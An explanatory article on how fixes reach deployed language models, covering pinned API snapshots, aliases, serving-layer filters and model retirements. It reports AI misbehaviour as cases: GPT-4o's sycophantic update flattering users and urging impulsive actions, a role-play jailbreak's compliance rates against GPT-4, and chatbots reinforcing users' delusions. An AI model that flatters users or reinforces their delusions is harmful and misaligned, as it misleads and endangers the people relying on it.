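# AI model copies that corrections cannot reach: pinned API versions, open weights and derivatives

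## How a deployed language model is corrected

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, train these models and can offer them both in their own chat applications and through an application programming interface (API). An API lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive an answer. Some developers also publish their models as files that anyone can download. The same model can therefore run in many places at once, and its developer controls only some of them.

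Developers often have to change a model after release because it flatters people, gives out dangerous instructions or gets something wrong. A correction is any change a developer makes to stop an unwanted behaviour. It usually alters only some copies of the model, and which ones depends largely on which part of the running system the developer changed.

### What runs when a model answers

A language model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. Large models have billions of them. A server loads the weights into memory and splits the incoming text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then computes a probability for every possible next token, uses a sampling procedure to pick one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This process doesn't change the weights, so a fault in the model's behaviour persists unless someone intervenes.

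The host (whoever operates the servers) runs a serving layer around the weights. This layer includes the system prompt, a block of instructions that the host places ahead of the user's text, and the safety classifier, a separate model that sorts text by type of harm so that the host can block or flag it. OpenAI's developer *Changelog* lists one such classifier, released in September 2024, which scores text and, for some categories, images.

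The serving layer may also include a router, which chooses a model for each request. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described a router in ChatGPT that sent the parts of a conversation showing acute distress to a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers.

Settings also affect how a deployed model behaves. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem in ChatGPT. In doing so it lowered the "Extended" setting by mistake, and it restored that setting on 4 February. OpenAI described all of these as changes to settings and did not mention new weights.

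The same weights can behave differently in two places. Someone using ChatGPT gets OpenAI's system prompt, while a company that calls the same model through the API writes its own.

### Checkpoints, snapshots and aliases

A checkpoint is one saved set of a model's weights. Developers save many checkpoints but release few. A snapshot is a checkpoint that a provider offers through its API under a separate identifier. OpenAI usually includes a date in the identifier, as in gpt-4.1-2025-04-14.

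An alias is a model name that the provider can redirect to a newer snapshot. In OpenAI's model list for developers, the name GPT-3.5 Turbo points to the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, while older snapshots such as gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 are listed separately. An application that uses the alias switches to the new snapshot whenever OpenAI redirects the alias, but one that uses a snapshot's exact identifier has a pinned version and stays on the same weights when newer ones appear.

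Some aliases are designed to be redirected to new model versions. In August 2024 OpenAI introduced chatgpt-4o-latest, described in its changelog as a "dynamic model", to point to whichever version of GPT-4o was running in ChatGPT. A later alias, chat-latest, does the same for newer models. OpenAI redirected it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026, according to its *Changelog*. OpenAI recommends other models for software in regular use and offers these aliases mainly for trying out its latest changes.

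### Four ways to change behaviour

The quickest correction is to edit the system prompt, which requires no training and takes effect once the servers load the new text. OpenAI did this in May 2025 to get GPT-4o to call its image generator when users asked for a picture, and in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. An edit normally affects only one product. It also does not change the weights, so any tendency that training produced remains and may reappear in a long conversation or after an unusual request.

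A host can instead add or adjust a filter, which here includes classifiers, monitors and routing rules. Changing a threshold on an existing classifier is quick, but building and testing a new one takes longer. Because a filter sits outside the weights, it can cover several snapshots, but only for the traffic that the host passes through it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it added automated checks for misaligned behaviour that can raise an alert or stop a conversation for review. It offered the model through two interfaces but described the checks only for supported requests to one of them, the Responses API. A classifier can catch instructions for making a weapon, but it is much less suited to a fault such as slightly excessive praise in nearly every answer.

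Replacing the weights changes the model itself, and how long it takes depends on what replaces them. A new checkpoint requires more training and testing. A rollback, which restores an earlier checkpoint, requires only that the developer has kept the old one. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model that it had deployed less than a week earlier, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. The change affects all model names that point to the replacement weights, and only those.

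Finally, the provider can retire a hosted model, which means shutting it down so that requests to it fail. A provider could do this at once, but it normally gives notice. On 28 May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT in 30 days and o3 in 90. It was removing little-used models, not dealing with a fault, so these notice periods are a poor guide to how quickly a provider would act in an emergency. Both removals applied only to ChatGPT, not the API. Conversations in a chat application can also continue after a model is removed, as they did with newer models when OpenAI took GPT-5.1 out of ChatGPT in March 2026.

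The reach of a correction is the share of running copies whose behaviour it changes. Suppose a hundred copies of a model are running, with 70 behind the developer's chat application, 20 behind a dated API snapshot and 10 on the machines of people who downloaded the weights. A new system prompt in the application has a reach of 70 per cent. A rollback in the application changes those 70 copies more thoroughly but has the same reach, because reach doesn't measure how much each copy changes. Retiring the snapshot as well brings the total to 90 per cent. The remaining ten copies change only if the people who downloaded them decide to change them.

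Counting copies is a flawed measure because a copy that serves a million people counts the same as one on a hobbyist's laptop. Outsiders can rarely calculate how many people use each copy, but they can often establish which kinds of copy a correction changed and which it missed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, most ChatGPT conversations used GPT-4o, and OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company had released several major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it the previous May. It rolled out another on 24 and 25 April, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

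Users soon found it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with them regardless of the merits of what they wrote. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), cites a Reddit user who proposed selling excrement on a stick as a novelty gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and, by the user's account, recommended investing $30,000 in it. OpenAI described more worrying behaviour in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, writing that the model had also been validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

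OpenAI monitored early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the update was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), Altman reported on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow later in the day. For some hours, the two groups were probably using different weights under the same model name.

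The Sunday-night prompt was a stopgap. Willison guessed that OpenAI had deleted an instruction to match the user's "vibe", but the company had not confirmed this when he wrote. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive whom The Decoder cited, explained that sycophancy learned through fine-tuning is in the model's weights, so it is hard to correct with prompting alone. OpenAI's account of the cause is consistent with his explanation.

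OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o by first training it on examples of good answers and then applying reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model generates responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings tend to favour agreeable answers.

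OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before launch, as did a trial with a small number of users, but none of the evaluations required for deployment measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the favourable results and later called that the wrong decision.

### Which copies changed

The GPT-4o update changed ChatGPT for everyone, as did the rollback, and users could not stay on the old version. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant asked for a way to defer such updates, as Windows allows, and another replied that OpenAI chooses the GPT-4o revision.

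The dated API snapshots almost certainly missed both. The changelog's dated releases of the main GPT-4o text model are gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20, both months older than the April update, and it records no such release in 2025. An application pinned to either kept the same weights throughout. Applications that used the plain name gpt-4o probably did too. According to an undated reply in another forum thread, *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality*, apparently from the spring of 2025, that name still pointed to the August 2024 snapshot.

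Sources appear to conflict on whether the update reached the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. The alias was defined to follow ChatGPT, and The Decoder wrote on 26 April that it still did. But Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025), written on the day of the announcement, reported that the new version was available only in ChatGPT and not yet through the API. Neowin's report is about this update specifically, while The Decoder's sentence may only restate the general rule.

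OpenAI's documents do not establish whether the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest ever served the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March, it stated in its release notes that the new version was also in the API as the newest snapshot of that alias. The entries for 25 and 29 April have no such statement, and OpenAI's longer explanation of 2 May discusses GPT-4o "in ChatGPT". The API changelog has no entry for the alias in late April, but it has none for the March update either, so the missing April entry proves little.

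If the alias did carry the April weights, its users had them without the Sunday-night repair, because that repair was an edit to ChatGPT's system prompt and API customers supply their own. They would have had to wait for the rollback. If the alias lagged behind ChatGPT, they may never have received the April update. Users could not have told which from the name, and OpenAI conceded that it had not announced the update proactively and that its release notes had given too little detail.

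Pinned applications did not receive the April 2025 update, just as they had not received the March improvements. As long as the provider keeps its promise not to change a snapshot, the snapshot receives neither bad updates nor fixes. This helped developers in April, partly by luck. OpenAI had planned to bring the March changes to a dated API model within weeks. If it had also released the April checkpoint as a dated snapshot, the rollback in ChatGPT would not have changed that snapshot, and any application pinned to it would have kept flattering its users until its developer picked another version or OpenAI shut the snapshot down.

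## Pinned versions: what stays fixed and what can still change

Applications pinned to a dated GPT-4o snapshot were almost certainly unaffected by the sycophantic update of April 2025, because OpenAI did not change those snapshots. Whether a developer can count on a model staying the same depends on what the provider has promised about the model name in the application's code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make different promises.

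### What providers promise

The most explicit guarantee is in Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises not to update "the weights or configuration of an existing model ID" and to release any updated version under a new ID. The ID is the name an application sends with each request, and the guarantee applies for as long as the ID exists.

Before Claude 4.6, Anthropic put a date in each model ID, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and also accepted the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the newest dated snapshot. From 4.6 on, IDs have no date, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but identifies one fixed snapshot. Anthropic says it is a common misconception that such names move to newer models.

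OpenAI tells developers that snapshots let them "lock in a specific version of the model" so that performance and behaviour stay consistent. This promise goes further than Anthropic's because it covers behaviour, but OpenAI does not specify which parts of the system it holds fixed. It also repeats the sentence in places where it doesn't apply. OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, which describes the alias that follows ChatGPT, includes it above a list whose only entry is chat-latest itself, so developers who use that name have no fixed version to lock in.

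GPT-6 Astra is a less clear case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists one snapshot, gpt-6-astra, and no dated version. OpenAI has redirected undated names before. On 13 January 2026, it pointed gpt-realtime-mini, a voice model, at a December 2025 snapshot and told developers which dated name to use if they needed the old one. Developers who want to pin Astra have only the undated name, and they can't tell from the name whether OpenAI would ever redirect it.

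Google sorts Gemini model names into four types. It recommends that most applications in regular use name a specific "stable" model, such as gemini-3.5-flash, but says only that stable models "usually don't change". A "latest" name, such as gemini-flash-latest, is an alias that Google switches to each new release. That release can be stable, preview or experimental, so a switch can move an application from a stable model to an experimental one. Google promises an email two weeks before each switch. Its guarantee for fixed names is weaker than Anthropic's, but it gives more definite notice of alias changes than OpenAI, which describes chat-latest as "regularly updated".

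### Changes around fixed weights

Even Anthropic's guarantee doesn't cover the serving layer. Anthropic says the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic can change while an ID stays the same. It expects the effects to be minor, and it tells developers who notice unexpected differences on a stable ID that the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. It promises to keep the "configuration" fixed but doesn't define the word, which evidently excludes those three parts.

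OpenAI has made several changes of this kind under unchanged names. In February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 run about 40 per cent faster for API customers by optimising the software that runs the model, and said the weights were unchanged. Such a change should have little effect on what the model writes. On 25 September it fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it had released three days earlier, worse at understanding images. It recommended that developers who send images rerun their evaluations.

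The image bug shows how hard it can be to separate the model from what surrounds it. The fault was in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into numbers the language model can process. An encoder is usually a neural network with its own weights, so the repair might have involved new weights, or it might equally have been a change to ordinary code that prepares the picture. OpenAI did not specify which. Either way, an application that names gpt-6-sol began giving different answers about images without any change to its own code.

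### Why developers pin

Developers find working prompts largely by trial and error, and they can trust a test result only while the same model is answering. This is why OpenAI strongly recommends in *Prompt engineering* that developers pin applications in regular use to specific snapshots and build tests. OpenAI warns that even two snapshots from the same model family can give different results. A participant in *Prompt Regression Testing*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a low-effort version of this practice, in which developers pin a dated ID and keep five to eight representative inputs with criteria for the answers.

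Pinning also lets developers find out later which model produced an answer. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) argues that an alias destroys this traceability, because nobody can tie a past run to a particular model. It recommends that developers name an immutable version, record it with each run and update it through a deliberate procedure. It calls the lack of an immutable version a "code smell", a programmers' term for a habit that makes software worse without being a bug. The paper expressly distinguishes this from a defect, and an application that uses an alias may work well for years.

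Their detection tool flagged aliases in 72 of 200 open-source Python systems that use language models. It raised 2,472 alerts, mostly because a project that adopts an alias tends to repeat it in many places. When the researchers checked 23 alerts by hand, 22 were correct. They did not estimate how many cases the tool missed, and open-source projects may differ from commercial ones, so 36 per cent is a rough figure for how common aliases are. They also slightly overstate what their remedy does, because they warn that weights, prompts and safety filters can all change behind an alias, but an immutable name keeps only the weights unchanged for certain.

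The best-known evidence for silent change comes from 2023, when many users believed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. In the revised version of the study, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime fell from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. The share of GPT-4's programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 per cent.

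Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed that reading in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They pointed out that the first version of the study had tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June one nearly always guessed "composite". The programming test was also flawed, because the June model wrapped its code in formatting marks that stopped it from running, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was correct.

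The critics were right about the second objection. When Chen and colleagues stripped the extra text in their revision, GPT-4's success rate rose from 52 per cent in March to 70 per cent in June. The disagreement about primes is harder to resolve. The revised test includes 500 composite numbers and still shows a large fall. But those composites were drawn at random, and many are even or end in 5, so a single easy step shows that they are not prime. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30. The March model could probably do the easy checks and only appeared to do the long ones.

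Both sides accept that the behaviour changed, which is enough to make the case for pinning. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that code built on the API might break when the model's behaviour changes. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI conceded at the time that performance on some tasks might have got worse. In his note *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren't convinced*, Willison remained sceptical of any decline but asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed every few months without documentation.

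The study compares two fixed snapshots, so it cannot show whether a single snapshot drifts. Developers sometimes complain that one has. A participant in another forum thread, *Behavior of the llm based on an old prompt*, accused OpenAI of changing gpt-4.1-mini-2025-04-14 while denying it. Such impressions are weak evidence, because a model whose weights never change can still give different answers to the same question. Chen and colleagues gave each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion survey twice. Between runs, 2.8 per cent of the March version's answers changed, as did 7.0 per cent of the June version's, compared with 27 per cent between the two versions. Small changes are difficult to tell from chance, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticises this study and several later ones for not stating how small a difference their methods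 could detect.

### What a pinned application misses

A developer who pins a model version to keep prompts working also misses any later safety fixes. Chen and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions to each model using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round safety training, that told the model to play an amoral chatbot. The March snapshot of GPT-4 answered 78 per cent of the questions directly, and the June snapshot answered 31 per cent.

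The June snapshot that resisted the jailbreak better also wrapped its code in formatting marks, which broke programs that expected bare code. Developers could not have the first change without the second, because a snapshot includes everything that training altered. I suspect many would reasonably have preferred the older version, whose faults they already knew.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had one model play a user drifting into mania or conspiracy theories and graded a chatbot's responses over 20 turns. In August 2025, harmful responses from the alias gpt-5-chat-latest, such as reinforcing a delusion, outweighed helpful ones by roughly ten to one. By early October, helpful responses outweighed harmful ones by a similar margin. Results for chatgpt-4o-latest barely changed over the same period, so a change in the testing procedure is an unlikely explanation.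 The comparison rests on only 14 conversations per model at each date, but the difference is very large. Anyone who had been able to freeze the August version would have kept the worse behaviour.

### Hard cases

A provider can correct an application that uses a pinned model version by running a new safety classifier on API traffic. The model itself does not change, so the correction lasts only while the provider keeps the classifier in place.

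The same mechanism can break a pinned application. In its guide to GPT-5.6, OpenAI tells developers that it is "continuously evolving" its safeguards. It says these safeguards may occasionally interrupt legitimate work, especially where defensive and offensive activity look alike at first. A security firm could pin its model, pass all its own tests and later find that the service has started blocking ordinary research into software flaws.

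Improving the system prompt in a provider's chat product does nothing for an application that supplies its own. Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest that a chat product and the API can behave very differently. GPT-4o referred users to outside help about 40 times as often in ChatGPT as it did through the API, and it behaved harmfully a little over half as much. The researchers could not isolate the cause, which might be the system prompt, filters, routing or differences in the weights. With GPT-5, the gap was much smaller and favored the API.

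Whether a developer who uses an alias has accepted every change depends partly on what the provider disclosed. OpenAI gives fair warning that chat-latest will change, so a developer who builds on it anyway has accepted this and taken on the work of checking the model. That is a good answer to a complaint that the model changed at all.

The argument that developers accept updates by using an alias is weaker when someone complains about a particular change. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for gpt-5-chat-latest between mid-August and early October 2025, when Kirgis and colleagues saw its behaviour reverse. Agreeing to updates in general does not mean agreeing to one that nobody announced. It also matters whether the developer could have refused the change. OpenAI named the old gpt-realtime-mini snapshot and kept it available, at least for a time, while chat-latest offers no earlier version to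 return to. Many developers who write a short name such as gpt-4o in their code may never have realised that it was an alias.

### One application, four corrections

Suppose a tenants' charity builds an assistant that drafts advice for people in dispute with their landlords. The charity pins the assistant to a dated snapshot, writes its own system prompt and checks the results against 200 past letters. Weeks later, the provider discovers that this snapshot tends to endorse whatever legal theory the user proposes. The assistant wrongly tells some tenants that they may stop paying rent.

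The provider first edits the system prompt in its own chat application. This doesn't affect the charity, because its requests never include that prompt. If the provider publishes the new wording, the charity can copy the useful part into its own instructions, but someone there has to notice the change and test it.

Next the provider adds a classifier that blocks plainly dangerous legal advice, and runs it on API traffic as well as in the chat application. The charity receives this correction immediately, without doing anything. Tenants now see a refusal or an error instead of the worst drafts, but drafts that only lean too far towards the tenant still get through. The charity's tests predate the classifier, so they don't show where it will also block good advice. If the provider had run the classifier only in its chat application, the charity would not have received the correction.

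The provider then trains a better model and releases it under a new date. Its chat application and its alias switch to the new version, but the charity's assistant stays on the old weights. To get the repair, the charity has to change the identifier, run the 200 letters again and fix whatever the new version does differently. Rolling the chat application back to an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, would not have changed the charity's assistant.

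Finally the provider retires the old snapshot. This correction reaches the charity even if no one there has been paying attention. Every request fails, so the assistant gives no advice, good or bad, until the charity moves it to another model.

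## Retiring a pinned version

Adding filters or releasing newer models leaves a pinned snapshot's weights unchanged, as happened in the charity's case. If the provider keeps its promise not to alter those weights, it must stop running them to change which weights process users' requests.

Retiring a pinned version affects every application that uses it through that host, because they all depend on the same servers. A developer who pins a snapshot has only its name, which stops working when the provider unloads the weights.

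A provider could instead put repaired weights behind the old identifier, and the applications would keep working. But developers would have no warning that their tests were out of date, and they could no longer trust a pinned identifier to keep the same weights. Retirement avoids changing the weights behind an identifier, but it leaves the application without a model until its developer chooses another, which may have faults of its own.

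A provider can also bring back a retired model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026), users protested and OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers.

### How much notice providers give

OpenAI and Anthropic call a model deprecated once they have announced its retirement, but it still works until its shutdown date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, and at least three months for image models and specialised variants, such as versions tuned for chat or coding. It may retire preview models with much less notice, such as two weeks.

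OpenAI exempts itself from these minimums when "safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". It doesn't define these concerns, so developers can't tell whether a model that flatters its users would qualify. In August 2026, OpenAI also promised in *Deprecations* to give as much notice as was reasonably possible in those cases, but it had removed that sentence by November.

OpenAI has usually given more notice before retiring a model than its rules require. Among the API models whose retirement it announced between April 2025 and July 2026, the shortest notice was 87 days, for the coding model codex-mini-latest. Even preview models got about three months. OpenAI cited no safety concern for any of these retirements. Where it gave a reason, it mentioned declining use, reliability or making it easier for developers to choose a model.

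Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown. OpenAI defines shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests through "the standard API", and it invites developers to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity for continued access. It doesn't say whether it would sell this capacity for a model it had retired for safety reasons. If it did, the customers who most wanted to keep the old behaviour could continue using the model.

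Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and its *Model deprecations* lists no exception for safety. It also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each current model, usually about a year after release. Its notice periods have shortened, from 189 days for Claude Opus 3 in 2025 to 60–62 days for each of the five retirements it announced between February and November 2026.

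Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again. Its retirements are therefore reversible in principle, though only Anthropic can reverse them.

These dates apply only to the platforms that each company runs. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, which also sell access to Claude, set their own retirement schedules, so a model that one host has shut down can still run on another. A developer that retires a model to correct a flaw would need the resellers to retire it too, and Anthropic doesn't explain whether it could require them to.

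Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, retires old versions in two steps. According to *Model retirements*, a copy of its documentation from April 2026, new customers lose access to a model version after 12 months, and existing customers may keep it for another six. Microsoft also upgrades some deployments automatically, after giving customers 60 days to try the newer model. An automatic upgrade avoids an outage, but it can give users a model the developer has never tested.

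### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o in stages, and its last dated snapshots will outlast the ChatGPT version by eleven months.

| Where GPT-4o ran | Announced | Shutdown | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| API: chatgpt-4o-latest | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| API: gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
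| API: gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that it did. Business, enterprise and education customers kept it until 3 April inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a particular task. OpenAI moved existing conversations to newer models, as it did again for GPT-5.1 in March. It can't do this for most API customers without overriding their choice of model, and their requests to a retired model will fail.

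OpenAI justified the removal partly by low demand, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. However, OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers, so most users could not have chosen it. And 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would still be several hundred thousand people.

Demand looked very different among businesses. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, examined records from customers who use it to track their language models. Its *State of AI Engineering* found that 22 per cent of these organisations were using GPT-4o in March 2026, and that it was still the most common model in the requests studied. Nineteen per cent were using Claude Sonnet 4.5, close to the share using its successor, Sonnet 4.6.

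The sample is drawn from Datadog's customers, who the company warns adopt cloud services more readily than businesses in general. The percentages include any organisation that used a model at all, and they don't separate developers who had pinned a snapshot from those who had written plain gpt-4o and never changed it. Still, the model OpenAI was removing from ChatGPT for lack of use was plainly in wide use through the API.

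### Three months instead of six

The last two dated GPT-4o snapshots appear to be generally available models, so OpenAI's rule requires at least six months' notice before they are retired. OpenAI gave 92 days' notice for them, and the same for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out the discrepancy six days after the announcement and noted that OpenAI had given no reason. OpenAI's list of retirements still gave none in mid-November. A 30 October thread on OpenAI's developer forum, titled as a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice", had no replies more than two weeks later.

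The safety exception is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI has not invoked it for these models, and a provider worried about an urgent danger would probably not leave four models running for another three months. The three-month rule for specialised variants doesn't seem to fit either, because OpenAI's examples are chat, coding and research versions of other models. OpenAI also hadn't announced the shutdown earlier, since its list in early August had no date for any of the four.

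On 1 October, two weeks before the GPT-4o announcement, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 a full six months' notice, so it had not shortened notice for every model. The January date may be related to fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a customer's own examples, but this is only a guess from the dates. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, eight days before it shuts down the four models and the versions customers have fine-tuned from them. Unless OpenAI offers another explanation, it seems simply to have departed from its stated minimum.

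The announcement is also unclear about the short names, because it lists only the dated snapshots. Digital Matters says most plug-ins call the short names gpt-4o-mini or gpt-4.1-mini. OpenAI has marked all four models as deprecated, so Digital Matters advises readers to assume the short names will stop working on the same day. For GPT-5 and o3, OpenAI listed the short and dated names together.

### What developers do when a model is retired

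*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) gives some evidence on how applications cope with retirements. Kim searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for commits (saved code changes, usually with a short explanatory message) that mentioned moving away from a retired model. The search covered 2024 to September 2026 and returned 22,555 commits, of which Kim matched 5,139 to retirements announced by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The timing results use the 3,933 that concerned models or interfaces already shut down.

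Two researchers independently read 300 of these matches and agreed that only 62 per cent recorded a real move away from the model. The rest were mostly updates to lists of models, or commits that happened to mention the name. After Kim used their judgements to adjust the totals, an estimated 82 per cent of migrations came after the shutdown date, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 79 to 84. The median migration came 39 days late.

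Kim's abstract describes these late migrations as coming after the application "had started failing", but the hand-checked sample does not support that for all of them. The readers classed 40 per cent of the genuine migrations after shutdown as repairs to a working product, 45 per cent as planned changes with no mention of a breakage, and 14 per cent as tidying of model lists. Some developers had probably stopped using the model earlier and cleaned up the code later, and others may not have mentioned the failure. Taking 40 per cent of the 82 per cent that came after shutdown suggests that about a third of all migrations were emergency repairs, which is still a lot but much less than four in five.

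The share of late migrations was 89 per cent for Anthropic's models, 66 per cent for OpenAI's and 64 per cent for Google's. Kim attributes much of the difference to the length of notice. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1, each with about 60 days' notice, there were 25 times as many fixes as the previous weekly rate. When OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, only about 14 per cent of migrations were late.

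Kim estimates that multiplying the notice period by about 2.7 cuts the odds of a late migration by roughly three quarters. This estimate is probably too confident, because notice length has only one value for each retirement, so hundreds of commits about the same model add little evidence about the effect of notice. Across 13 retirements, the correlation between longer notice and fewer late migrations was moderate and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The Assistants API is also a poor comparison, as Kim concedes, because leaving it means rewriting code rather than changing a model name, which may itself make developers plan ahead.

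The results for individual retirements suggest a smaller effect. Before any adjustment for wrong matches, the late share averages 89 per cent across the six Anthropic models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. It averages 77 per cent across five OpenAI retirements with about six to eight months' notice, so even then most projects in this sample didn't move until the model was gone. For one of those retirements, a preview version of GPT-4 that could read images, 97 per cent of migrations were late despite 183 days' notice.

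An undated alias gives developers little protection from a retirement, because it helps only if the provider redirects it to a newer model before the old one disappears. Anthropic's retirement of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, covers both the dated identifier and the undated claude-opus-4-5. This may help explain why dated pins rarely appeared as the cause of trouble in Kim's data, where the two readers agreed that a pinned snapshot was the immediate cause in only 6 of 118 genuine migrations. Kim treats that figure as a lower bound because the readers agreed less on this question than on the others.

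Hard-coding was far more common. In 94 per cent of migrations, developers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name into the program instead of a settings file. The repair was usually small, with a median of six added lines for applications that only send prompts and read the answers. But only 9 per cent of late fixes arrived within a week of the shutdown and 55 per cent within three months.

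In 14 of 180 genuine migrations, the application had hidden the failure by catching the error and returning something else, such as an apology or an empty result. One app for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Users of these applications don't know that the old model is gone, and they may trust whatever has replaced it.

Few developers seem to test the new model carefully. Only 4.5 per cent of the commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, which check that an update hasn't broken existing features. Switching models can also require more than changing the model name. GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends in place of GPT-4o, by default reasons before it answers, and Digital Matters warns that this can slow replies and break older plug-ins.

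Kim's method misses abandoned projects and developers who changed models without naming the old one in a commit. It also covers only public code on GitHub, much of which may be hobby work. A bank with a team responsible for its chatbot would probably be better at migrating on time. However, Kim found no sign that popular projects were. Projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, migrated late about as often as those with none.

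### Choosing how long to wait

When a provider retires a model because of a fault, a longer notice period exposes users to the fault for longer. Suppose a pinned snapshot handles a million conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one of every thousand. Extending the notice from 60 days to 180 would allow up to 120,000 more bad conversations, fewer if some developers leave early. In return, developers would have four more months to find and test a replacement.

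Kim's figures weaken the case for the longer wait. If most projects don't move until the shutdown, much of the extra notice goes unused while the fault continues. But the developers who use it may have the applications that matter most. A hospital can't safely replace the model behind a clinical tool in two weeks, and an abrupt outage could do more harm than the fault.

The length of notice should therefore depend a good deal on the severity of the fault. A model that helps people make weapons is worth switching off at once, even if thousands of applications break. Six months of warning is easier to defend for a model that is slightly too agreeable. Kim argues that longer notice costs providers little, because only 8 per cent of the migrations that named a new model went to a different company. That is a fair point about routine retirements, but it leaves out the harm to people who keep receiving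 the faulty answers.

Providers can make the choice less stark. They can filter the worst answers during the notice period, if a classifier can recognise the fault. They can also close a model to new customers first, as Microsoft does, so that no new applications start to depend on it. Better warnings would help too. Providers announce retirements by email, but Kim found developers who learned of one only when their requests failed. He points out that the account's email address may belong to a contractor, and suggests putting a warning in the API's responses, where the running program would receive it. OpenAI now lets developers look up each model's shutdown date through the API, but their software still has to request it.

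### Users who wanted to keep GPT-4o

The trade-off depends on everyone agreeing that the old behaviour is a fault, and many GPT-4o users did not agree. When OpenAI brought the model back in 2025, it acknowledged that some subscribers preferred its conversational style and warmth and needed more time to move their creative work. Altman promised them ample notice of any future retirement, according to Nairametrics, but they got 15 days.

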